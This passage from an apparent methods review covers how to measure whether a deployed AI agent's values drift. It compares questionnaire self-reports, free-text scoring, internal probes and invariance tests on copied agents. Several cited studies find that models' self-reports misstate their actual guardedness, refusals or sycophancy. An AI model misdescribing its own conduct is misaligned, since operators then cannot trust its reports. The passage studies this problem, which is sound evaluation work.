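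An analyst could compare waves of one agent in the same way. But Chen and colleagues measured "action" with a third questionnaire, about willingness to share data, so their results concern consistency between answers. They also could not fit the statistical model to language models that gave nearly the same answers every time. A very consistent agent would present the same problem.

### Self-reports and observed behaviour

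Studies that observe behaviour have mostly found weak links between behaviour and self-reports. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave twelve instruction-tuned models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, then tested them on tasks such as a card game that measures risk-taking. Only about 24 per cent of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those were in the direction found in humans, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

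The direction of the associations is more informative than their statistical significance, because a weak but real relation would often miss significance but would not be in the wrong direction half the time. One exception was Qwen3 235B, the largest Qwen model tested, whose associations matched the human direction in 82 per cent of cases.

Han and colleagues also instructed models to be agreeable. This strongly raised self-reported agreeableness, but had weak and inconsistent effects on sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion. An operator who tells an agent to be warm might similarly raise its benevolence score and change little else.

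Such results could mean that models' self-reports are uninformative, or that human traits are the wrong categories for models. To separate these explanations, Contreras wrote 300 items about things models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests (*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, June 2026). Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

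A factor analysis of the 240 rating items produced five scales with 100 items in total. Responsiveness covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, deference covers staying within the request and withholding judgement, and guardedness covers caution and refusal. Boldness covers original and opinionated answers, and verbosity covers unrequested additions. Contreras then collected 2,500 answers from the same models to 20 ordinary user requests. Three AI judges rated all the answers, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows the scales' reliability and the correlations across the 25 models.

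| Scale | Alpha | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | 0.97 | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | 0.94 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.93 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | – | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The people and the AI judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports had almost no relation to the people's ratings. Noise in those ratings cannot explain this, since it would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, because people rated it most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

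Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is 71 per cent of the highest value the noise allowed, although the confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted answer length in words (0.12), so it seems to reflect unrequested additions more than length.

These results show that stable loadings guarantee little. Contreras extracted the factors separately from the first 15 and the last 15 runs, and the loadings were nearly identical, with congruence coefficients of at least 0.957. Two waves of one questionnaire could produce loadings this similar even if the answers were unrelated to conduct. The same 25 models also supplied both halves, which makes agreement easier to obtain. Although the loadings replicated, five factors did not describe the answers adequately. The five-factor model had a CFI of 0.53 in its strict form and 0.65 in a more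 flexible one, against the usual threshold of 0.95.

On responsiveness, self-reports matched the AI judges' ratings much better than people's ratings. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04, without correction for multiple tests), and differences in length, formatting and enthusiasm did not explain it. With 25 models, Contreras could not rule out that the self-reports and both sets of ratings all reflected one property with different amounts of noise. A researcher who validated a questionnaire only against AI judges might therefore accept a scale that people's ratings would not support.

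The study does not establish whether the gap comes from self-description or from the rating format. Contreras also wrote items that describe a scenario and offer four options, and the two kinds of item ranked the models in unrelated orders (an average correlation of −0.07). The results concern differences between models. A rise in a single agent's self-reported guardedness over eight months might still accompany more frequent refusals, even though the scale cannot rank different models.

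### Ratings, choices and free answers

A questionnaire that fails as a general description of a model could still predict the model's answers to closely matched questions. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 5,144 situations from four collections and 35 model configurations (models with fixed settings). Each configuration rated possible responses to a situation one at a time, chose between pairs of them in both orders, and wrote a free answer. The researchers analysed the ratings, choices and free answers separately.

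In one situation, GLM-4.7's ratings, choices and free answer differed so much that an average of the three would describe none of them. It gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. When it had to choose between responses, a different one won all eight comparisons, and its free answer was about legal options, safety and regaining control.

To test whether ratings predict choices, Chetvergov and colleagues scored each pair 1 if the configuration chose the option it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the other, and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. They averaged these scores within each of the four collections, averaged the four results and subtracted 0.5, the value expected by chance. Seventeen configurations had usable data, and their median was 0.228, so a typical one chose the higher-rated option about 73 per cent of the time, with ties counted as half. All 17 scored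 above chance in every collection. Ten also met all the study's requirements for coverage, statistical significance and consistency across collections.

No configuration met the standard for one value profile shared by ratings, choices and free answers. The standard required valid value scores for at least 80 per cent of cases in every collection, and no configuration reached that, partly because the main scoring method found no value in 47 per cent of free answers. In all 18 configurations with enough data for an estimate, profiles inferred from ratings and free answers for the same situation resembled each other slightly more than profiles from randomly paired situations. The results therefore leave a shared profile unproven but do not show that the profiles differ, and a better scoring method might find a shared one.

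These results support the claim that, in situations like the ones tested, ten configurations tend to choose the options they rate higher. They are not enough to claim that a model "values benevolence" in whatever it does. A PVQ score is an especially poor guide to what a model will write, because rankings of the ten values from the 40-item PVQ had almost no correlation with rankings from free answers (0.04, in 14 configurations).

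The order of the options also affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test it, so an operator who showed each pair in only one order could mistake a change in the agent's sensitivity to order for a change in its values. A change of question format could cause a similar mistake. Conformity and benevolence ranked highest in the ratings, self-direction and conformity in the choices, and benevolence and security in the free answers. An operator who used ratings at deployment and free answers eight months later might report that security had become more important to an agent that had not changed.

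### What self-reports may still predict

Researchers from the *Personality Illusion* group later argued that such tests set too high a standard for self-reports. Even in people, broad traits predict specific acts poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Intentions about a specific act predict it better, with a correlation of about 0.47. An item about general caution therefore predicts play in a card game less well than an item about how carefully the respondent intends to turn over the cards.

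Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared the two kinds of item in eleven models. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers about specific acts correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average in three of the four tasks, a level similar to that in people. The best Big Five trait for each of these tasks reached only about 0.06. The picture changed when the task was in a new conversation:

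| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The last column shows how strongly a model's behaviour in one arrangement correlated with its behaviour in the other. Sycophancy was not consistent between the two, so an earlier self-report could hardly have predicted it. Models tended to adopt whatever policy the questionnaire had just asked them about, but this influence disappeared in a new conversation. Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive relation between self-report and behaviour in separate conversations.

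A self-report can fail as a trait measure and still be informative. In tests of implicit bias, models produced more stereotyped associations when they expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes, so the score is misleading if taken at face value. But the reversed relation was about as strong in separate conversations, so an operator who knew about it could use the score for prediction.

There is a reasonable case for using self-reports for narrow purposes. An operator does not need a general measure of benevolence if an agent's answers about handling complaints reliably predict how it handles them. But the operator would have to establish this for each kind of behaviour and check it again later, because Kocielnik and colleagues compared conversations rather than months of work.

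Memory could also make the score predict behaviour better at the second wave. If the agent remembers its first questionnaire, its earlier answers may influence its later behaviour, as they did within a single conversation.

### Values inferred from free text

If self-reports are unreliable, researchers can infer values from what a model writes in ordinary use. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, proposed a method with three steps. A language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) breaks a text into short statements that may reveal a value, such as "acting generously by giving found money to a police officer". A second model, ValueLlama, judges whether each statement is relevant to a given value and estimates the probabilities that it supports or opposes that value. The statement's score is

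P(support) − P(oppose),

and the text's author gets the average over all relevant statements. On 200 test items, ValueLlama judged relevance correctly in 90.0 per cent of cases and direction in 91.5 per cent.

Across 17 models, questionnaires produced almost entirely positive correlations between the ten values, as one would expect if the models differed mainly in how readily they agree. The text method produced positive correlations between neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle and negative correlations between opposing ones. It also predicted which of two models was safer with 85.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 56.7 per cent for questionnaires.

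Both results may overstate how well the method works. Ye and colleagues suggest that ValueLlama has learned how values relate to each other and that this affects its scores, so the circle may come partly from ValueLlama. The safety comparison used answers to prompts from the same benchmark family that supplied the safety scores, an advantage the questionnaires did not have. In 791 blogs written by people, the method's scores for the four broad groups of values correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09 with those from an established dictionary of value words, although the dictionary misses values that a text only implies.

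Either of the two models in the chain could change over time. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a commercial service that its provider can alter or withdraw. *STONIC* shows that results can depend heavily on the scorer. Its main method, which combined a similar first step with ValueLlama, detected more than one value in 26 per cent of free answers. Another scorer, FULCRA, detected more than one in 96 per cent of the same answers. Human annotation is also an imperfect standard, since Chetvergov and colleagues found only moderate agreement among annotators about which values a text expressed.

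An operator can avoid a change of scorer by keeping the original texts and scoring both waves again with the same models. This is an advantage over questionnaires, because nobody can put new questions to an agent state that no longer exists. But a fixed scorer may still treat the two waves differently. If the agent has learned to tell every customer how glad it is to help, the scorer may give it a higher benevolence score even though it solves the same problems in the same way. The topics may also have changed. For example, an agent that handles more complaints in winter has more occasions to express concern.

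Some studies use a general-purpose model as the scorer. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) used GPT-4o to score answers from ten models, and the scores correlated at 0.87 with the models' own PVQ ratings. Given what Contreras found, that correlation alone would be weak support. The study also found that GPT-4o agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

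### Questionnaires set in realistic situations

A less drastic alternative keeps the questionnaire but replaces abstract portraits with situations that users bring to models. *Established Psychometric vs. Ecologically Valid Questionnaires* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared the PVQ with Value Portrait, a set of 104 real requests with five possible responses to each. In one request, a person asks how to plan a wedding while their fiancé's father is seriously ill. The model rates how similar each response is to its own thoughts, on the same six-point scale as the PVQ.

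In ten models, scores from the 40-item PVQ and Value Portrait differed by an average of 0.74 points. The two ranked the ten values similarly in some models (0.91 in GPT-4o), largely because universalism and benevolence ranked high on both, but not in others (−0.08 in GPT-4.1 nano). Items for the same value also correlated less with each other in Value Portrait than in the PVQ, with an average correlation for benevolence of 0.24 compared with 0.83.

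Choi and colleagues think the PVQ only appears more consistent because models recognise what its items are about. The way Value Portrait links items to values offers another explanation. It links a response to a value if, in a sample of 46 people, ratings of the response correlated above 0.3 with PVQ scores for that value. With 520 responses and ten values, about 110 of the 5,200 possible links would pass this threshold by chance even if none were real. Only 284 responses have any link to a value, so some of the inconsistency may come from wrongly linked items.

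These links are also the part most likely to drift. They describe how people with certain values responded to a situation at one time, and an agent that has since handled hundreds of similar cases may prefer a response because it has worked before. Value Portrait also still relies on ratings. *STONIC* found that ratings predicted choices less well in this collection (median 0.120) than in the other three (medians of at least 0.222).

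In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned 155 questionnaire statements into 2,262 dilemmas and asked 25 models for advice on them. Each dilemma has one action that fits the original statement and one that opposes it. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip and hasn't checked their savings. Another model then judged which action each free-text answer recommended.

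All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the dilemmas. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the middle of a rating scale need not correspond to 50 per cent of choices. Even a cautious adviser may often recommend acting quickly if the dilemmas make it attractive. The stronger evidence against the self-reports is that they often failed to predict which models were more impulsive than others, even though each dilemma came directly from a statement that the models had rated.

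When a model answered the same dilemma 20 times, it usually recommended the same action more than 90 per cent of the time, even where people were evenly divided. A gradual shift in priorities may therefore go unnoticed until it changes the model's advice on a particular dilemma, and the score then jumps.

### Probes of internal activity

Probes do not rely on the wording of answers. *Don't Ask*, the study of eight models described earlier, compared probe readings with the models' own 0-to-9 ratings of states such as wellbeing. Over ten turns of conversation, the ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe readings fell. Where ratings were significantly and positively associated with earlier probe readings, the probe explained on average only 2.0 per cent of the variance in the ratings.

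A question about the model's state moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the next ordinary user message, and a question about the length of the last answer moved it just as far. Ratings were more closely related to the reading taken after the question, where the probe explained 13.6 per cent of the variance in the significant cases. A rating may therefore reflect a state that the question helped to create.

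There is causal evidence, however, that models use some internal information when they rate themselves. When the researchers pushed a model's internal activity along a probe's direction, the rating moved as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the information was not specific to the state being rated. The rating was more strongly associated with its own probe than with the probes for the other three states in only 9 of the 32 combinations. The models had 1 to 27 billion parameters and the states were emotional, so the results may not extend to values or to the largest models.

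A probe's readings can drift even if nobody alters the probe. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model may represent a piece of information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual at the end, or the reverse. Representations of general information mostly stayed the same, while those of information relevant to the conversation changed. A probe could therefore pass an operator's check on general statements and still give misleading readings about customers, the main subject of the agent's memory.

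Probes may also fail to carry over from one kind of situation to another. In *STONIC*, probes trained on one collection of situations predicted ratings in the others well, but predicted choices slightly worse than a baseline with shuffled labels. If the operator retrains the agent or replaces its model, the operator no longer knows what the old probe measures. A new probe would have its own direction and scale, so the operator would have to show that equal readings from the two probes mean the same thing.

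## How to run an invariance study on one changing agent

Behavioural evidence can show whether a score is useful, but the operator still has to test whether the questionnaire measured the same thing on both occasions. The usual test fits a factor model, which needs answers from many respondents, and the customer-service agent is only one. The operator cannot solve this by giving the agent the questionnaire several hundred times at each wave and treating each repetition as a separate respondent.

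### Why repetition does not create a population

Suppose the operator saves a snapshot of the agent and puts every item to a fresh copy of it in a new session. The answer to item *i* in repetition *r* is

xᵢᵣ = μᵢ + eᵢᵣ,

where μᵢ is the snapshot's average answer to the item and *e* is chance variation. Two sessions share only the snapshot, which is the same in every repetition, so their chance variation is independent. For any two different items,

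cov(xᵢᵣ, xⱼᵣ) = cov(eᵢᵣ, eⱼᵣ) = 0.

In the factor model, the covariance between two items is λᵢλⱼ var(η). The construct η cannot vary between repetitions of one fixed state, so var(η) is 0 and the data contain no information about the loadings λ. Software may still return loadings, but it will have fitted them to noise, which is present only when randomness is switched on.

The operator can create covariance between items by changing something between repetitions, such as the wording of the instructions, and using each version for all the items. Some researchers deliberately treat one model as a population of responses to different prompts, as Ye and colleagues explain. The factors then describe how the model reacts to prompts, which may have little to do with how its values change over months of work.

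Putting all the items in one session also creates covariance. If the second answer moves by φ points for every point by which the first departs from its average, then

cov(x₁, x₂) = φ var(x₁),

even though the construct has not varied. Sühr and colleagues tried a version of this. They fixed a model's answer to the first item of a personality inventory at one of the five options, then asked the other 59 items in the same conversation. This produced enough variation to analyse, but Llama 2's answers formed two components instead of the expected five. GPT-4's answers separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items even less than when it played characters. Such components may describe only how one answer influences the next.

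Repetition still helps reduce noise. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three items twice with identical prompts, and the two answers matched exactly only 70.5 per cent of the time. Averages over 35 repeated items were much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.915.

### Four substitutes for a population

Researchers need respondents that differ, and there are four ways to get them. Each answers a different question:

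| Source of differences | Question it can answer | Main limitation for a changing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Characters that the agent plays | Do scores follow instructed differences in values? | The loadings may describe how the agent interprets instructions |
| Different models | Do the items distinguish models as the theory predicts? | The differences come from separate training histories |
| Copies of the agent with different work histories | Does the questionnaire work the same way as the agent gains experience? | The copies start out identical |
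| Many waves of one agent | Do the items rise and fall together within this agent? | The agent must answer dozens of times and may change throughout |

The choice depends on what counts as a respondent. Meyer and colleagues counted each model as one respondent, but they say that what makes a model an individual is an open question. Sühr and colleagues asked whether GPT-4 is a single individual whose answers vary or a population from which each prompt draws a new individual. For a study of change, the natural respondent is an agent state, because the operator wants to compare states.

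The respondents also have to differ enough to measure. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave eight models an 18-item questionnaire ten times each. Average scores varied more between models than one model's scores varied between runs, but less than scores vary between people. Copies of a single agent will probably be more alike than different models are, so measuring their differences requires more precise scores.

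### Structure within and between individuals

Psychologists face a similar problem when they apply results from groups to individuals. In *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, Molenaar (2015) describes psychological data as a box with axes for persons, variables and occasions. A slice at one occasion shows how people differ, while a slice through one person shows how that person varies over time. If the process is ergodic, the two slices have the same statistical structure.

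For normally distributed data, ergodicity requires that every person follow the same model and that the model stay stable over time, with constant means and no cycles. Learning and adaptation usually involve growth or decline, which violates the stability requirement. An agent designed to learn from its customers therefore does not meet it.

In people, results within individuals can differ greatly from results across a group. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes an analysis of six samples by Fisher and colleagues, in which variance was up to four times larger within individuals than in groups. Fear and avoidance correlated only positively between people, but within people the correlation was absent in one subgroup and negative in a few individuals, who seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid. A factor structure found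 across many agents could likewise fail to describe how one agent changes.

However, an operator does not need full ergodicity. Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, separate the way a questionnaire measures a construct from the way the construct itself develops. In their model, the answers of person *i* at time *t* are

yᵢₜ = τ + Ληᵢₜ + εᵢₜ.

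The intercepts τ, loadings Λ and residual variances must be the same for everyone at all times, but the construct η can follow a different course in each person. Under this weaker condition, an agent's scores remain comparable even if its benevolence rises, falls or jumps.

Adolf and colleagues illustrated the test with students who had rated their daily state on 30 adjectives for 90 days. They analysed three of the students on twelve adjectives for extraversion and agreeableness. In every pairwise comparison, the best model had equal loadings but unequal intercepts, so the researchers could compare how the students' states varied but not their average levels. The example is small, and for one student it was doubtful that the agreeableness items measured a single dimension.

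Their models assumed constant parameters, so they could not test invariance over time in general. Instead, they tested whether one student's bad temper affected the agreeableness ratings directly, beyond any effect through agreeableness itself. A significance test suggested that it did (p = 0.02), but a criterion with a heavier penalty for complexity favoured the model without the effect. An operator could run the same test on an agent, replacing bad temper with the size of the agent's memory or the number of recent complaints.

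With latent Markov factor analysis, an analyst can look for changes in measurement without naming a cause in advance. The method sorts observations into a few hidden states, each with its own factor model (Vogelsmeier, Vermunt and De Roover, 2022, *How to explore within-person and between-person measurement model differences*). Scores are comparable within a state. The method also estimates how likely a respondent is to move from one state to another, and whether outside events make a move more likely.

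One synthetic example, inspired by a real study, has 100 people with reduced capacity for pleasure, each of whom reports their emotions about 48 times. The analysis found three states with different factors, and nobody stayed in one state throughout. People were more likely to enter or remain in the "displeasure" state after unpleasant events. For an AI agent, the events could be memory updates or new instructions, and the results could show which of them tend to precede a change in how the questionnaire measures its values.

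A real change in values could also show up as a change in measurement. The method sets the average of the construct to zero within each state, so the intercepts absorb any difference in that average. A sudden rise in benevolence could therefore look like a move to a new state. The original method also assumes continuous answers. *Latent Markov Latent Trait Analysis for Exploring Measurement Model Changes* (Vogelsmeier, Vermunt and colleagues, 2020) extends it to data that aren't continuous, and this version would suit a five- or six-point scale better.

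### The copied-agent design

An operator can make a population by copying the agent. The operator takes a complete snapshot at deployment, including the weights, memory, context, tools and skills, and makes, for example, 200 copies from it. Each copy gets a different set of customer conversations, drawn at random from the same pool. Any later differences between the copies come from their histories and from chance.

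*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* describes "conditional ergodicity", in which the structures within and between people may match once researchers control for influences that affect the two levels differently. The agent's copies start with the same weights, instructions and tools, so many of these influences are already controlled, more than is possible in studies of people.

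The copies are identical on the first day, which means that the operator cannot estimate loadings then. The first full wave has to wait until their histories have diverged, perhaps after two months, with the second after eight. The deployment snapshot can still provide average answers. If the intercepts and loadings from the later waves also applied at deployment, a single level of benevolence κ₀ would reproduce all the averages:

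μᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢκ₀.

With six items, the operator has six averages and only one unknown, which leaves five conditions to test. This test matters for the opening case, in which the company compares the agent with how it was on the first day.

At each wave, the operator saves a snapshot of every copy, questions duplicates of the snapshot and then deletes the duplicates. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for long coding sessions in *ContextEcho*, so the questions did not affect the original session. They questioned models at 12 points in a session of 9,643 agent steps. As a control, they replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length. A judge model rated from 0 to 3 how closely the answers kept to an assistant's usual manner. In the main example, the real session lowered the rating by 0.72 on average.

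The difference was already present at the earliest point and did not grow steadily, so an operator should take some snapshots soon after deployment. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions changed the answers by a comparable amount, so Ding and colleagues do not attribute the effect to the specific history of any one session. Comparing copies with different real histories can help separate the effect of particular experiences from the effect of doing any work at all.

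If an agent has persistent memory, each copy that answers the questionnaire needs its own memory store, so that the questionnaire can't enter the working agent's memory through a shared one. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) copies an agent's stored memories or skills at each checkpoint and tests the copy on new episodes.

The operator puts each item to a separate duplicate and averages several repetitions. Suppose the copies' true levels of benevolence have a standard deviation of 0.2, and chance adds a standard deviation of 0.4 to a single score. The reliability of that score is only

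0.2² / (0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.20.

Averaging ten repetitions cuts the chance variance to a tenth and raises the reliability to 0.71. Repeating an item to one fixed state also measures the chance part of the item's residual variance directly, which is rarely possible with people. The operator can then subtract that part and see whether the part due to the item's specific content has changed.

The questionnaire needs equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so the operator cannot use the PVQ unchanged. The wording and response format should stay the same at every wave. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, paraphrasing the items kept the scores in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99) but still moved them by 0.15 scale points on average. If an agent's values appear to change slightly between waves, rewording could therefore account for a noticeable part of the difference.

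Finally, the operator gives other duplicates a set of customer cases and records what they do. The cases, refund budget and scoring method must be the same at each wave, and the cases must not appear in the copies' work histories.

Most of the cost comes from creating the histories. Giving 40 items ten times each to 200 copies in two waves takes 160,000 short sessions, but each copy also has to do months of work. A cheaper study could write memories from old customer records directly into the copies. It would test the effect of stored information but miss changes that arise when an agent acts and receives feedback.

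### Locating the source of a shift

If scores differ between waves, the operator will want to know which part of the agent caused the difference. *ENGRAM* (2026) surveys systems that learn by updating their weights, memory or skills, sometimes in combination. These parts are stored separately, so the operator can swap them between snapshots.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends removing one component and repeating the evaluation with everything else fixed. It also says that testing memory requires at least three conditions and that the length of the context can itself change behaviour. The comparison of real, neutral and absent memories proposed earlier meets this requirement. Removing only part of the real memory may not be informative, since Dabas and colleagues found that a small share of biased memories could cause nearly the maximum change in an agent's tool settings.

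Removing one component at a time can also mislead. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, changed an agent's self-description from careful to decisive, let it accumulate memories from users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then restored the original description. A judge model scored how decisive the agent's answers were:

| Self-description | Without accumulated memory | With accumulated memory |
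|---|---|---|
| Original, careful | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Edited, decisive | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Memory made no difference while the edited description was in place, but it raised the score by 3.4 points once the original description was restored, so about two thirds of the initial 5.0-point shift remained. An operator who removed the memory only while the edited description was active would conclude that memory had no effect.

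Tallam calls the experiment preliminary. It used five tasks and one small model. No control agent had the same conversations under the original description from the start, so the memories might have had the same effect without any edit to the description. The table still illustrates why an operator should test combinations of components.

Two versions each of the weights, memory and skills make eight combinations. If nobody has retrained the agent or replaced its model, the weights are the same and four combinations are enough. The operator should estimate the trait, the response bias and the behaviour for every combination. If the first-day agent agrees more with every item when given the later memory, but its trait estimate and behaviour stay the same, the memory has probably changed how the agent uses the response scale.

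Some combinations will be unnatural; for example, skills written for a new model may work poorly with the old one. The result of removing a component applies only to the configuration from which the operator removed it. The comparison can identify what produces a shift under test conditions, but it may not reproduce the order in which the changes happened during the agent's actual work.

### Fitting the models

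The analyst fits the configural, metric, scalar and strict models in that order, with one row of data per copy. Each item's residuals should be free to correlate across waves. If factors estimated from the copies do not fit even at a single wave, there is no common measurement model to test over time.

All the copies come from one original agent. This causes no statistical problem if the question is about that agent, because independently drawn histories give independent information about what it might have become. The results do not extend to agents with other weights. The operator could cover those only by repeating the study with several original agents and treating the copies of each as a cluster. Plisiecki and colleagues compared 67 pairs of models using cluster-robust intervals, which allow for similarities among related models.

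Copies that share customers or a skill library are less independent. Suppose the operator runs 200 copies in ten groups of 20, and each group serves the same customers. If answers within a group correlate at 0.1, the variance of an average grows by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9,

so 200 copies provide only as much information about the average as 69 independent ones.

A small study can easily miss a violation of invariance. Suppose one item's intercept has risen by 0.3 and, apart from any change in benevolence, the change in the copies' answers to that item has a standard deviation of 0.8. With 20 copies, the standard error of the mean change is 0.18, and a test at the 5 per cent level would miss the shift more than half the time. The operator should not treat a nonsignificant result from such a study as evidence that the intercept stayed the same.

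Equivalence bounds avoid this error. Before collecting data, the operator decides how large a shift would be harmless, for example 0.1 points. The study then supports invariance only if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the shift lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1. With 200 copies, the interval extends about 0.09 on either side of the estimate, so the study could support invariance only if the estimate were almost exactly zero. With 20 copies, the interval would be too wide to support invariance whatever the estimate. The same approach works for loadings, with bounds based on how much a difference would alter the conclusions.

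The bounds should be well below the change in values the operator wants to detect. If no intercept shifts by more than 0.1, these shifts cannot move the average score by more than 0.1. The bounds don't protect against all the forward-keyed items shifting together, so the scale also needs reverse-keyed items.

### A rise in agreement that looks like a change in values

Suppose an agent answers a balanced benevolence scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3. The equations of Meyer and colleagues give these estimates for two waves:

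| | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3 + (4.0 − 2.4)/2 = 3.8 | (4.0 + 2.4)/2 − 3 = 0.2 |
| Eight months later | 4.4 | 2.8 | 3 + (4.4 − 2.8)/2 = 3.8 | (4.4 + 2.8)/2 − 3 = 0.6 |

A scale with only the forward-keyed items would show a rise of 0.4 in benevolence, but the whole increase counts as response bias.

This calculation uses averages rather than covariances between items, so it works for a single agent without a population of copies. Suppose the operator asks ten items of each kind ten times each, and single answers have a standard deviation of 0.7. The estimated change in the trait then has a 95 per cent margin of about ±0.14, so the data would be compatible with a small real change in either direction.

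The conclusion depends on several assumptions, the most important being that bias affects forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items equally. If a rise in bias moves the reverse-keyed items *d* times as much as the others, the change in the trait is

0.4 × (*d* − 1) / (*d* + 1).

Benevolence has not changed if *d* is 1, has fallen by 0.13 if *d* is 0.5, and has risen by 0.13 if *d* is 2. The assumption that both kinds of item reflect benevolence equally strongly matters less here, because equal rises in the two means would still imply no change in benevolence even if the reverse-keyed items were only half as sensitive to it.

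The equations also assume that the items kept their meaning. The means would be the same as in the table if benevolence had risen by 0.4 and the agent had reinterpreted the reverse-keyed items in a way that raised its answers to them by 0.8. The operator could detect this with factor models fitted to the copies if only some reverse-keyed items had shifted, but would need evidence from behaviour if all of them had shifted together.

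The limits described earlier also apply, since the equations do not separate a wish to look benevolent from the trait or correct for a shift towards extreme answers. The operator must also estimate the bias from the value questionnaire itself. Among the models Meyer and colleagues tested, the average size of the bias was 0.30 for personality scales and 0.51 for risk instruments, so an estimate from one questionnaire cannot correct another.

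### What to report when a level fails

A failed test limits what the operator can conclude from the scores but does not make the data useless. The advice of Vogelsmeier and colleagues for human studies translates to agents as follows:

| First level that fails | What the operator can still report | What the operator cannot report |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Changes in single answers and behaviour, and the factors found at each wave | A change in one benevolence score |
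| Metric | The same, and that the pattern of factors stayed the same | Changes in average benevolence or in its relations with other constructs |
| Scalar | Whether copies kept their rank order, and how benevolence relates to behaviour at each wave | A change in average benevolence, unless enough items remained invariant |
| Strict | A change in average benevolence, with a separate estimate of precision for each wave | A comparison that assumes equally noisy scores, such as the share below a fixed cut-off |

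If configural invariance fails because benevolence has split into caring and dependability, the operator can report that the agent now treats the two differently. The operator could also run a new test on the items for just one of them, since those may have kept the same structure. Any scale chosen after seeing the results needs to be confirmed in new copies of the agent.

Metric failure does not always mean that the construct has a new meaning. Molenaar gives the example of radar stations tracking several aircraft. In the statistical model, each aircraft is a factor, and the loadings are its reflected signals at the stations. The loadings change constantly as the aircraft move, but the aircraft remain the same, which the radar operator can confirm by other means. If the agent's operator wants to make the same argument about benevolence, they need comparable evidence, such as a stable relation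 between the construct and considerate treatment of customers.

If scalar invariance fails, partial invariance may still allow a comparison of averages. The operator should say which items the analysis treated as unchanged and why, then repeat the analysis with other plausible sets of items. If average benevolence rises by 0.2 with one set and by 0.6 with another, the report should give both figures. If the direction of the change also depends on the set, the operator can report only that particular answers changed.

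If the agent's results fall within the equivalence bounds on every test, the operator can report a change in the measured construct, along with the assumptions about bias. This conclusion applies to the original agent only if its own answers also fit the model estimated from the copies. If the copies answer so similarly that no factor model can be estimated, the operator cannot test invariance. The operator can then report the changes in answers and behaviour, and present the estimates of trait and bias as conditional on assumptions the study could not test.
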